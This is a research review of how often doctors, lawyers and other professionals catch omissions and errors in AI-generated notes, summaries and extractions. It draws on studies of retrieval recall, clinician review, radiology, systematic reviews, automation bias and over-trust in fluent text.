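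A complete note is more likely when the source is shorter. The consultations in Fox and colleagues' benchmark averaged about 25 to 33 core facts, depending on the collection. With 30 facts, a recall of 95% and a catch rate of 50%, the chance of a complete note is 47%.

In practice, misses are often correlated, for instance because a tool cannot read a scanned annex. Suppose the 100 items are spread evenly over 20 documents, and the tool captures everything in a document 95% of the time and nothing the other 5%. The reviewer notices half of the missing documents and recovers all their items. The expected number of missing items is still 2.5, but the chance of a complete deliverable rises from 8% to about 60%, and an incomplete deliverable now lacks at least five items. A firm can therefore learn little from the expected number of missing items about how often its work is incomplete, or how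 much is missing when it is.

It is more worrying if the reviewer tends to miss the same things as the tool. If both tend to overlook conditions in footnotes, the reviewer will catch fewer of the tool's real omissions than one would expect from a test with more obvious omissions.

Like recall, the calculation treats all 100 items as equally important. Suppose ten of them could each decide the matter alone. With a catch rate of 50%, the chance that all ten are present is 78%. If the reviewer concentrates on those ten and finds 90% of the gaps among them, that chance rises to 95%, even though the chance that all 100 items are present remains below 10%. Concentrating on the decisive items is a sensible use of limited time when the reviewer knows what they look like, but it would not help the solicitor who has no reason to expect a letter from the landlord.

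### What the lawyers in the STAIRS study believed

People can badly misjudge completeness even when they know the subject well. The classic evidence is *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985), a study of STAIRS, an IBM program that searched the full text of documents for words and combinations of words. The collection held just under 40,000 documents, or roughly 350,000 pages, assembled for the defence of a large corporate lawsuit. Blair wrote in *STAIRS Redux* (1996) that the case concerned the construction of San Francisco's BART rail system and that the parties had just settled it when the study took place.

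The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned them into searches. The lawyers rated each document they received as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could ask for as many further searches as they wanted. They had said beforehand that they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied with the results, and so believed that at least 75% had been found.

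To find out what the searches had missed, Blair and Maron chose groups of unretrieved documents that seemed likely to contain relevant ones. They drew random samples from these groups and sent them to the lawyers, who did not know that the samples differed from ordinary search results. Across the 40 requests measured this way, average precision was 79% and average recall was 20%. The recall figure is a maximum, because the researchers could not sample from all the unretrieved documents.

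The searches failed mainly because people had described the same things in different words. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, but some of those involved had called it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". For another request, the paralegals searched with three key terms, and the researchers later found 26 more that led to relevant documents.

Blair and Maron thought it unreasonable to expect the lawyers to suspect any of this. Nobody could remember such a large collection, and people are much better at recognising information than recalling it. When the researchers sent the lawyers the same documents again, they recognised the relevant ones with almost perfect consistency. They could have judged the missing documents if they had seen them.

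The lawyers had seen plenty of documents, and most were relevant. According to Blair, most requests had between 100 and 200 relevant documents. At average recall, a lawyer whose request had 150 would have received about 30 and not seen the other 120. Blair applies a phrase from Don Swanson, an earlier researcher in the field, who used "fallacy of abundance" for the mistake of assuming that a search has missed little because it has found a lot.

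The study doesn't establish that the lawyers mistook precision for recall. Blair and Maron compared the searches that satisfied the lawyers at the first attempt with all the searches. Average precision was 85.4% in the first group and 79% overall, but the difference was not statistically significant. Recall didn't clearly improve when the lawyers ran the searches themselves. On five requests, they averaged 15.2% recall and the paralegals averaged 10.7%, which was also not a significant difference.

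The researchers' own checks show how easily a partial check can falsely reassure. As a control, they sampled at random from the whole collection and found no missed relevant documents. With 120 missed documents among 40,000, a random sample of 100 would contain none about three times in four. Blair adds that an evaluator who searches half-heartedly for missed documents will report high recall.

One critic of the study, Salton (1986), whom Blair quotes, argued that such recall was typical of working systems and even high by their standards. That is an objection to singling out STAIRS, but it doesn't address the difference between the 75% recall the lawyers believed they had and the 20% they received. Blair also reports that a later study of searches for case law, and internal tests at the legal publisher Westlaw, found similarly poor retrieval.

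Only two lawyers took part, and the software matched exact words. A current language model would probably connect "unfortunate situation" with an accident, so the 20% recall is weak evidence of how much today's tools would find. The lawyers' misjudgement is more relevant, because they had to estimate completeness from the retrieved documents alone. A reviewer who has only a tool's table or summary has to do the same.

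## How many errors and omissions professionals catch

In experiments where researchers had planted or labelled the errors beforehand, medical professionals missed on average about 40% to 75% of omissions. Where the same people were also tested on false statements, they did no better at catching those. People who verify AI-extracted data for systematic reviews appear to do much better, but the studies of them mostly measure something other than the share of errors caught.

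### Replies to patients' messages

Biro, Handley and colleagues, who tested two AI scribes, also studied how physicians review AI drafts. For *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), they gave 20 primary care physicians at 13 sites in one Baltimore–Washington area hospital system 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it in the simulation, and the researchers checked whether their edits removed the errors.

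At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the errors in each of four flawed AI-generated drafts, according to PcMED Project's summary for clinicians, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. On average, a physician missed the errors in 66.6% of these drafts, and only one addressed the errors in all four.

Some of the errors were factual and others were harmful omissions. Fox and colleagues read the study as showing that physicians caught both kinds at roughly the same rate, with omissions at about a quarter to a third. The totals in the summary support this. Twenty physicians each reviewing four drafts had 80 chances to catch an error, so an average miss rate of 66.6% means 53 or 54 misses. At least 13 physicians missed the error in each draft, which accounts for 52 of those misses and leaves only one or two more. Each draft therefore had 13 to 15 misses, a catch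 rate of 25% to 35%, whatever kind of error it contained.

These physicians overlooked the omissions about as often as the factual errors, but four drafts are too few to establish a general rule. One physician more or less changes a draft's catch rate by five percentage points, and a different omission might have been much easier to spot.

The study's conditions also differ from those of most extraction work. Fox and colleagues note that the physicians reviewed the drafts without a source document, so they had only the patient's message and their own medical knowledge. An omission from a reply may be advice the patient needed, such as an instruction to seek urgent care, and a physician would have to supply it from knowledge rather than find it in a file. The study also measured corrections, so a physician who noticed a problem but decided it didn't matter would have counted as missing it.

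In a survey, 95% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. Only one physician had corrected all four erroneous drafts, so at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had left at least one of those four uncorrected.

### Clinicians searching for omissions

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested reviewers under more favourable conditions. Three clinicians each reviewed 25 AI-written summaries with the source alongside, for a total of 75 reviews. The sources came from a collection of simulated consultations, averaging 52 sentences, and a collection of hospital records, averaging 115. The clinicians were asked to read the source and the summary, highlight any important source sentences missing from the summary, and edit the summary.

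The clinicians worked unaided in 38 of the reviews. In the other 37, assigned at random, software had flagged source sentences that a second model rated as important and probably missing from the summary. It had also flagged summary sentences that the source did not seem to support.

| | Unaided | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions the clinicians highlighted themselves | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions that either the clinicians or the software marked | 50.4% | 79.0% |
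| Hallucinated sentences the clinicians removed or rewrote | 47% | 56% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

Three unaided clinicians who had the source and were looking for omissions found 70%, 63% and 20% of them, an average of about half. All three were co-authors of the paper, and with so few readers, a different third clinician could have changed the average considerably.

The 79.0% figure counts an omission as covered if the software flagged it, even if the clinician took no notice. The clinicians independently highlighted only about half of the flagged sentences. Their own detection rate rose by 9.9 percentage points, and all three clinicians improved, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.08) and could be due to chance.

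The flags did not measurably improve the finished summaries either. The AI model GPT-5 relabelled 70 of the edited summaries, and by its labels, editing had lowered the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without flags. This result depends on the model's judgement, because clinicians did not score the final versions. One clinician also reported rewriting most summaries from scratch and therefore relying less on the annotations. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a noticed omission as a repaired one, because the client or patient benefits only if the reviewer adds the missing item to the deliverable.

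GPT-5 had also made the list of omissions that Bedi and colleagues used to measure the clinicians' performance. It used a summary written by a person to help decide which source sentences a good summary should retain, and such summaries have gaps of their own. In another part of the study, two clinicians labelled every sentence in a sample of documents. They agreed with the model about omissions nearly as well as with each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their average agreement with the model was 0.80 for hospital records and 0.66 for consultations, compared with 0.85 and 0.72 with each other.

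During the reviews, however, only 15.2% of the sentences that unaided clinicians highlighted (33 per review) were on the model's list. Either the clinicians highlighted many sentences that the summary already covered or did not need, or the list lacked much that they considered important.

Judging by the average lengths in the two collections, 33 sentences are more than a third of a typical source. Someone who highlighted a third of the sentences at random would, on average, catch a third of the omissions, so 50.4% is better than guessing, but not by a wide margin. A reviewer who marked fewer sentences would probably have found fewer omissions. The result with flags needs the same comparison, because the highlighted and flagged sentences together made up roughly half of the source, and a random half would catch about half of the omissions.

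The clinicians also spent longer on the task than a busy practice might allow. *For the record*, a review of ambient voice technology in dentistry and other health care, cites a simulation in which clinicians took a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. The documents differ, so the times are only loosely comparable, but they suggest that a routine note gets less than 11.4 minutes of deliberate searching. The unaided clinicians took 8.4 seconds per source sentence. The longest hospital records that Bedi and colleagues used to test their software averaged 358 sentences, which would take about 50 minutes to review at that pace.

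### Radiology reports

The highest catch rates for omissions come from radiology. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started with 200 error-free reports, chosen at random from 7,435 CT, MRI and X-ray reports from the First Affiliated Hospital of Jinan University in China. According to Fox and colleagues, twelve radiologists who looked for word-level omissions in such reports caught a mean of 61.8% of the omissions, with a range of 42% to 92%.

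A missing word is a much smaller gap than a missing finding, and the surrounding text often helps the reader notice it. If a report mentions a nodule in "the lobe of the right lung", a word such as "upper" is visibly missing. Other omissions leave a sentence that reads normally. If "no fracture" loses its first word, its meaning is reversed, and the reader can catch the error only by checking the scan or the rest of the report. Reports in this study had separate sections for the findings and the radiologist's overall impression, so a reader could notice a gap in one by reading the other, but there is no similar clue when an extracted table omits a contract.

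*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment by Gertz and colleagues in which radiologists did better still. The researchers planted common errors in radiology reports, including omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, while attending radiologists and residents caught 80.0%. These figures combine all the error types, including misspellings, which anyone who reads the sentence can see. The gap between 61.8% and 80% or more may mean that omissions were harder to catch, but it may equally reflect different readers and reports.

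The reports are short enough for a radiologist to read every word, so the fastest human reader in the experiment took 25.1 seconds per report. Speed therefore does not seem to have been the obstacle to catching errors. If the average from Shen and colleagues is representative, a reviewer who reads every word of a short text can still overlook two omissions in five.

### Verification of extracted data

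Results for human review are more encouraging in studies of systematic reviews. These studies compare a person who verifies a model's extraction with a person working alone.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models*, describe a pilot study of TrialMind, a tool they built for systematic reviews. Each of the two participants extracted data from five clinical studies by hand, and verified and corrected TrialMind's extractions from five others. The verified extractions were on average 23.5% more accurate than the manual ones and took 63.4% less time. The advantage was smallest for details of study design, which readers can usually find in the abstract, and larger for details of the participants and results, which are deeper in the text.

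*Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* found a similar time saving. People took 36 minutes on average to extract the data from a study, while the model took 26.6 seconds and a person then needed 13 minutes to review its output. The model's entries agreed with those of a human reviewer 91.45% of the time in one systematic review and 89.31% in another, but only 77.5% of the time for statistical results. These percentages indicate how much there was to correct but don't measure how much the person corrected.

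A verified extraction can be more accurate than manual work even if the verifier misses most of the tool's errors. Suppose a tool fills 90 of 100 fields correctly and the verifier catches three of the ten errors. The finished table has 93 correct fields, 16% more than the 80 that a person working alone might have got right. The improvement depends on the tool's accuracy and how much people leave out when working alone, as well as on the catch rate. It is therefore not enough to show that people who check tables are much better at catching errors than physicians who check prose.

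That is a good argument for using such tools, since the person who relies on a systematic review cares about the finished table. It does not show that the person who signed the review would have noticed an omission. Wang and colleagues measured overall accuracy and did not report how many missing items their participants recovered. Their sample had only two people and ten extractions in each condition, and they were testing their own product.

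Human review can be very effective. *For the record* cites evidence that it reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition is supposed to reproduce the clinician's dictation word for word, so a reviewer with the recording can check the note against it from beginning to end without having to decide which parts of a conversation belong in the note. The result is weak evidence of how well reviewers catch errors when a tool has selected some content and discarded the rest.

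### Whether forms explain the better results

One plausible reason verified extraction succeeds is that the tool fills in a fixed form, where a missing value can leave a visible blank.

TrialMind's errors show how much this could help. Wang and colleagues examined 76 errors the tool made when extracting trial results. In 37 of them the field was blank, 27 because the tool missed data that the document contained and 10 because the data were outside the text it had received, for example in an appendix. In three more, the tool had invented a value, and the researchers found these easy to identify because the tool gave no reference for them. In the other 36, the field contained a wrong value. For example, the tool might give the number of all patients who received a therapy when the review needed only those with lung cancer.

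So about half of the errors were blanks that users could see. Users of TrialMind can also click on a value to see the passage it came from. A prose summary of the same article would have shown neither the blanks nor the source passages.

However, a filled-in field may still be incomplete. In *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025) compared entries from Elicit, an AI research assistant, with data that one person had extracted and another had checked, using seven fields for each of 20 trials. In 45.7% of these comparisons, Elicit's entry partly matched the human one but lacked some important information. A reviewer who looked only for empty fields would have passed all of these entries.

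Elicit's entries were incomplete in none of the trials for study design, 35% for the number of participants, 70% for the interventions and 95% for the effects of the intervention. When one field covers several results, one of them can be missing without the field being empty. Using a separate field for each outcome would make a missing result show up as a blank, but the form's designer would have to know which outcomes to include.

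Bianchi and colleagues caution that a shorter entry is not necessarily worse, since Elicit may have prioritized different details. They ran the extractions in August and September 2024, and Elicit has since added features such as extracting data from tables. The human data also had gaps, even though a second person had checked the first person's work. In 29.3% of the comparisons, Elicit supplied correct information that the people had left out, though some of it may not have been relevant.

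Another part of the TrialMind pilot suggests that forms are not the whole explanation. The same two participants each worked on four systematic reviews, choosing the ten most relevant of 100 candidate articles for each review, with no form to fill in. For half of the reviews, TrialMind had already ranked the candidates. With the ranking, the participants' recall was 71.4% higher in relative terms and the work took 44.2% less time. The tool put the likely articles at the top but left all 100 on the list, so participants could still find an article it had ranked too low.

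None of these studies gave reviewers the same material both as a form and as prose, so none isolated the effect of the form. The links to source passages, the shorter documents and the weak performance of people working alone could also explain the better results.

### Whether omissions are harder to catch than errors

The two experiments that tested the same people on omissions and on other errors did not find that omissions were harder to identify. *For the record* suggests that they may be particularly difficult. This is a reasonable expectation because searching for a gap takes more work than looking up a statement, and the radiology results are compatible with it.

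Physicians who reviewed replies to patients caught roughly a quarter to a third of the errors and a similar share of the omissions. In the experiment by Bedi and colleagues, unaided clinicians highlighted 50.4% of the omissions and removed or rewrote 47% of the hallucinated sentences. These two percentages are only roughly comparable. Highlighting a sentence is easier than repairing a summary, which raises the figure for omissions, but clinicians who rewrite a whole summary will remove some false sentences without noticing that they were false, which raises the figure for hallucinations. When software flagged sentences for them, the clinicians changed 51% of the hallucinated sentences it had marked and 58% of those it had not, so much of their editing was evidently not a response to particular errors.

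Fox and colleagues take the result from patient messages as a sign that difficulty with omissions is specific to AI reviewers rather than inherent in reviewing. They may be right, but four drafts are too few to support such a general conclusion. A difference between omissions and errors was also less likely to appear under the conditions of both experiments.

The physicians with the patient messages had no source to check a doubtful statement against, so they had to rely on their own knowledge to catch both errors and omissions. Bedi and colleagues also removed the difference between checking for errors and checking for omissions, but in another way. Their clinicians read the source and were told to search for missing content, which many reviewers would not do unprompted. Neither experiment represents the most common situation in professional work, where the source is available, the reviewer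 consults it only when something in the output looks doubtful, and nobody has said that anything is missing. Omissions should be hardest to catch in that situation.

Current evidence suggests that reviewers catch too few false statements and too few omissions. There is no good evidence that they catch omissions less often when both are equally open to checking, but the studies are too small to show that the rates are equal. If a tool produces more omissions than fabrications, as the scribe in the University of California pilot did, more omissions will remain in the finished work even if reviewers catch both at the same rate.

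The earlier example of a consultation with 30 material facts and a tool that finds 95% of them can be used to estimate the practical effect of these catch rates. If nobody reviews the note, it has a 21% chance of being complete. A reviewer who catches a third of the omissions raises this to 36%, one who catches half raises it to 47%, and one who matches the radiologists' average of 61.8% raises it to 56%. Review is clearly worth doing, but in this example more than two notes in five would still be missing something material even at the radiologists' catch rate.

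Some omissions may be harder to find than any that researchers planted or labelled in these experiments. Fox and colleagues collected the published figures on human detection and found none for facts that are missing from where they belong but appear elsewhere in the document. Bedi and colleagues counted every important sentence equally, so they did not measure whether clinicians are better at noticing omissions that could change a patient's treatment. Professional training ought to help with those, but that has to be tested separately.

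All of these experiments come from medicine or medical research, and their catch rates may not carry over to lawyers or consultants. The clinicians who found half of the omissions had read the whole source. At their pace of 8.4 seconds per sentence, a contract of 2,000 sentences would take nearly five hours, and a data room can contain thousands of contracts. A lawyer who reviews the tool's table without opening most of the contracts is more like the physicians who had no source document. Those physicians could at least draw on medical knowledge to judge what a reply to a patient should include, but a lawyer cannot work out from legal knowledge what a landlord wrote in a particular letter.

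## Over-trust in fluent output

Over-trust means relying on a tool more, or checking it less, than its error rate and the stakes justify. Low catch rates alone do not show over-trust, because a reviewer can search carefully and still miss an omission, or can sensibly decide that a tool is accurate enough to need only a quick look. Distinguishing over-trust from justified reliance requires at least a rough estimate of the value of checking.

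### What a check is worth

A check is worth making when

p × d × L > the cost of the check

where *p* is the chance that the document contains a material error, *d* is the catch rate and *L* is the loss that an uncaught error would cause. Omissions count as errors here. Suppose the tenant's solicitor believes that her tool's notes have a 2% chance of containing a material error, that a review would catch half of such errors, and that one would cost £50,000. The review is then worth 2% × 0.5 × £50,000 = £500. If it takes £300 of her time, she should do it.

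The formula assumes that she corrects every error she finds. It also gives a 2% chance of losing £50,000 the same weight as a certain loss of £1,000, so it undervalues the check when losing £50,000 would ruin the client.

| Situation | p | d | L counted | Calculated value of a £300 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2% | 50% | £50,000 | £500 |
| Better tool | 1% | 50% | £50,000 | £250 |
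| Firm counts only its own share of the loss | 2% | 50% | £20,000 | £200 |
| Reviewer guesses *p* from polished prose | 0.5% | 50% | £50,000 | £125 |
| Review rarely finds this kind of error | 2% | 10% | £50,000 | £100 |

A solicitor using the better tool can reasonably skip the £300 check. The check breaks even at a 1.2% chance of error. Below that, the solicitor's time is better spent on another file or on a cheaper check of the few terms that could decide the case. Professional rules may still require a review, as NHS England's guidance does for every scribe note.

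The next two rows show how the calculation goes wrong. In the first, a firm that would pay only £20,000 of the loss has a financial reason to skip the check, even though the check would save the firm and its client a combined £500. Anyone who pays for reviews but doesn't bear the losses has the same incentive. In the second, the reviewer takes good prose as evidence that errors are unlikely and so values the check at £125, but it is worth £500 if the true chance of error is still 2%.

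The calculation in the last row is correct, but the method of checking needs to change. Rereading the output isn't worth £300 if it catches only one omission in ten, yet the expected loss from omissions is still £1,000. The same review can be worth its cost for catching false statements but not for catching omissions, so it helps to work out its value separately for each.

Reviewers rarely know *p* or *d*, so they estimate them from experience with the tool and from the document in front of them. Research on automation, visual search and judgement suggests several reasons those estimates may be too favourable.

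### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output without checking it, or to overlook what the aid does not flag. Much of the early research concerned aviation. For *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a flight simulation a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. These participants did worse at monitoring than participants without it. They missed events that the computer failed to announce, and they followed its recommendations even when these contradicted their training and the other instruments, which were always right.

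Researchers in this field call a missed event an "omission error", which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines as a person's failure to act because the AI did not prompt them. An omission in a clinical note or contract table is a gap in the text, which can lead to an omission error by the person using it. Suppose a tool fails to list a clause that requires a customer's consent to a sale. If the lawyer therefore never asks for that consent, she has made an omission error. If she opens the contract and finds the clause, she has not made one, though the table is still incomplete.

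The flight experiments are therefore relevant to gaps in extracted material, but the participants had an easier task than most reviewers. They only had to look at their instruments to find the correct information, whereas a lawyer may have to read a long contract to find what is missing from a table extracted from it. According to research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an AI output more when it is harder to check, so over-trust could be worse with long sources.

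In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies of automation bias and of complacency, meaning insufficient monitoring of a system that usually works. They found both problems in experts and beginners. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed both to how people divide their attention. Someone who trusts an aid gives more attention to other tasks, which is partly what the aid is for. This is a fault only when the person withdraws more attention than the aid's reliability justifies.

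The size of the effect varies considerably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the task, the interface and people's accountability among the influences on it. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether an offender would reoffend. Evidence of bias was much weaker in studies where experts did a task from their own work, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to check. Results from online workers may therefore not apply to doctors and lawyers, but recent experiments have also found large effects among professionals.

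### Experiments with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Forty-four physicians each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half were offered correct recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants consulted the recommendations.

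Assessors scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Scores averaged 84.9% in the group given correct recommendations and 73.3% in the group given flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages appear to include the three cases without planted errors. If they do, and the whole loss came from the flawed cases, the loss averaged about 28 points on those cases.

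The trial had no group without AI, so some of the difference may be because correct recommendations helped, not because wrong ones hurt. A reviewer who ignored a bad suggestion and worked out the answer alone would score lower than one who received a good suggestion, without having trusted the tool too much.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had thirteen Spanish family physicians carry out 260 deliberately difficult consultations with simulated patients, and recorded what the AI would have suggested even when the physician could not see it. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for physicians who could not. Much of what looks like deference may therefore be people and software making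 the same mistake.

The 17-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and with so few physicians the study could easily have missed a real effect. The tool also improved the physicians' overall performance, with the correct diagnosis among their answers (up to three) in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. The company that makes the tool is one of the authors' listed affiliations.

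People may also accept advice that they trust less. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) showed 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short cases, each with an AI recommendation. Eleven of the recommendations were wrong. Participants accepted half of these, even though they learned the correct answer after each case and could see how often the AI failed. Before learning the answer, they rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale than in correct ones.

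On average, then, participants noticed some difference between good and bad advice. The figures do not show that the same people who had doubts went on to accept the advice. Most participants were nurses, who do not usually make such diagnoses alone, and their mistakes affected no patients and could lose them only points.

### Whether experience and training help

Experience appears to offer some protection against over-trust. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the following 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists,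 the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

In an exploratory analysis of trust ratings, Choudhury and colleagues also found that participants with more than ten years' experience distinguished more sharply between correct and incorrect recommendations. These ratings do not directly show which recommendations participants accepted.

The evidence on training is weaker. All 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to critically evaluate their output, yet wrong recommendations still lowered their scores. The trial did not include untrained physicians, so it is unknown whether the course helped.

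Scepticism may not be enough either. In an experiment described in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most participating physicians gave those patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them. Neither their general attitude to AI nor how reliable they considered the system made a measurable difference.

Other experts have shown much more resistance. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing AI advice. In 560 assessments with AI support, they moved from the correct to the wrong side of a 25% threshold 38 times (about 7%), and from the wrong to the correct side 29 times. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so it understates how often wrong advice changed a correct judgement.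 Still, the experts stayed on their original side of the threshold in the great majority of cases, and making an initial estimate may have helped. Time pressure did not change how often they gave up a correct judgement, although it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

### How far these results apply to omissions

These experiments measured responses to wrong recommendations. Participants saw a specific claim and, at least in the written cases, had the patient's details to check it against. Something in the case or the advice seems to have made Choudhury and colleagues' participants hesitate over wrong recommendations. A reviewer often has no such cue when information has been omitted.

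This suggests that over-trust could do more harm when the AI's output leaves something out. That is only an inference, however, and physicians who reviewed replies to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors. The experiments are good evidence that professionals sometimes stop looking for alternatives once an AI has supplied an answer, but they do not measure how often professionals would overlook missing facts.

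The closest evidence on gaps comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans and kept GPT-4's actual mistakes. One group received a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another a list of five possible diagnoses, and a third a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. A control group worked without AI.

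| Format of the advice | Times radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was also wrong. For the list, the figures measure agreement with the top diagnosis. Only the group with step-by-step reasoning was significantly more accurate than the control group, by 12.2 percentage points.

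Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a longer list creates an illusion of completeness. They draw on earlier research into fault trees, which are diagrams of the possible causes of a failure. When a diagram had more branches, people were less likely to consider causes it left out. The GPT-4 list given to the radiologists lacked the correct diagnosis in 4 of the 20 cases. A table of 36 clauses could similarly lead a lawyer to feel that it must include everything important.

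The study was not designed to test that explanation. Each percentage is based on only four to seven wrong diagnoses, and the cases were not the same for every format. Some radiologists would also have reached the wrong diagnosis unaided, as the Spanish physicians did. Still, a gap of more than 30 points between formats is large enough to take seriously when choosing how a tool should present its results.

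### When errors are rare

A reliable tool creates another difficulty, because people may become worse at noticing something they seldom encounter. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for particular objects in cluttered images and varied how many of the images contained one. People missed a larger share of the objects when they were rare. This low-prevalence effect is a concern in baggage screening and mammography, where most images contain nothing of interest.

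In the University of California pilot of AI scribes, 94.7% of the notes had no serious errors. Bala similarly argues that such a good record tempts doctors to stop checking, while a scribe that was wrong half the time would keep them alert. The second claim is doubtful, because participants in Choudhury and colleagues' study accepted half of the AI's wrong recommendations even though it was wrong slightly more than half the time. Frequent errors evidently don't guarantee careful review, at least when people find it hard to work out the answer for themselves.

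It is also uncertain how strongly the low-prevalence effect applies to documents. If 5.3% of notes contain a serious error, a doctor who reviews 20 notes a day will see about one such error daily, which is not rare. If the rate were one note in a thousand, the doctor would see one about every ten weeks, and the comparison with baggage screening would be more plausible. But reading a note is different from scanning an image, and the reviewer may not know what is missing, while someone searching images knows what the target looks like.

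A falling catch rate also doesn't necessarily make the finished work worse. Suppose a firm replaces a tool that makes a material error in 2% of documents with one that does so in 0.5%, and the reviewers' catch rate drops from 50% to 30% because errors have become rare. The share of documents that go out with an error falls from 1% to 0.35%. Even if the reviewers caught nothing, it would be 0.5%. A better tool becomes a problem mainly when a firm assumes review is as effective as before and so uses the tool for more serious work or for many more documents.

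Rare errors also make *p* difficult to estimate from experience. A reviewer knows only about the errors she catches or hears about from others. Suppose 2% of a tool's outputs contain a material omission and she notices one in ten of them. She will find one omission per 500 documents on average, and may conclude that the rate is 0.2%. With an estimate that low, most checks look like a waste of money. Choudhury and colleagues told their participants the right answer after each case, but a lawyer may learn of a missing clause only years later, if at all.

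### Fluent and confident text

Many people worry that language models invite over-trust because they write so well. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but identified no studies that tested it directly. The related evidence is mixed.

Psychologists have long known that ease of reading can affect judgements of truth. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz showed people short statements in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were slightly more likely to judge the easily read statements true. The study tested only the legibility of isolated statements, so it doesn't establish that a professional who has the source available will believe a well-written report.

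Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, tested something closer to professional reading. They asked 69 people with expertise in machine learning to rate three kinds of research abstract: human-written originals, versions of those originals edited by a language model, and the model's own summaries of the full papers. Readers rated the edited abstracts best for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness. For the edits, the model was given only the original abstract and the paper's title, so it had no further findings to add. Better presentation seems to have made readers trust much the same content more.

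But the same readers gave the lowest ratings to the abstracts the model wrote from the full papers, so they did not trust every text it produced. They also could not reliably tell which abstracts involved AI, and their beliefs about authorship affected their ratings. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, is small and old by current standards, and a stronger one might have written better summaries. Most importantly, Akpinar and colleagues measured how trustworthy the abstracts seemed, not whether readers noticed missing results.

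Spitzer and colleagues' results also suggest that good prose doesn't fully explain over-trust. GPT-4 wrote both the lists, which averaged 209 words, and the step-by-step explanations, which averaged 189. But radiologists repeated the AI's wrong diagnosis far more often when given the lists. What readers could test in the text appears to have mattered more than how much explanation it contained.

Abioye (2026), a product lead in commercial litigation, cites research by Shaw and Nave at Wharton in which, he says, users accepted an AI tool's wrong but confident and plausible answers 80% of the time. That figure alone does not show how much the confidence contributed. To measure that, researchers would have to compare those answers with the same wrong answers in more hesitant language.

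In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, some German trainees in general practice named fluent, plausible answers as a possible source of bias, and three described times when an output had almost influenced them too much. Most also said they had encountered invented or incorrect information. Clients may be in a weaker position than professionals because they cannot easily check what they are told. Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, found that lay people favoured legal advice from a language model over advice from lawyers, even though they could tell the two apart better than chance.

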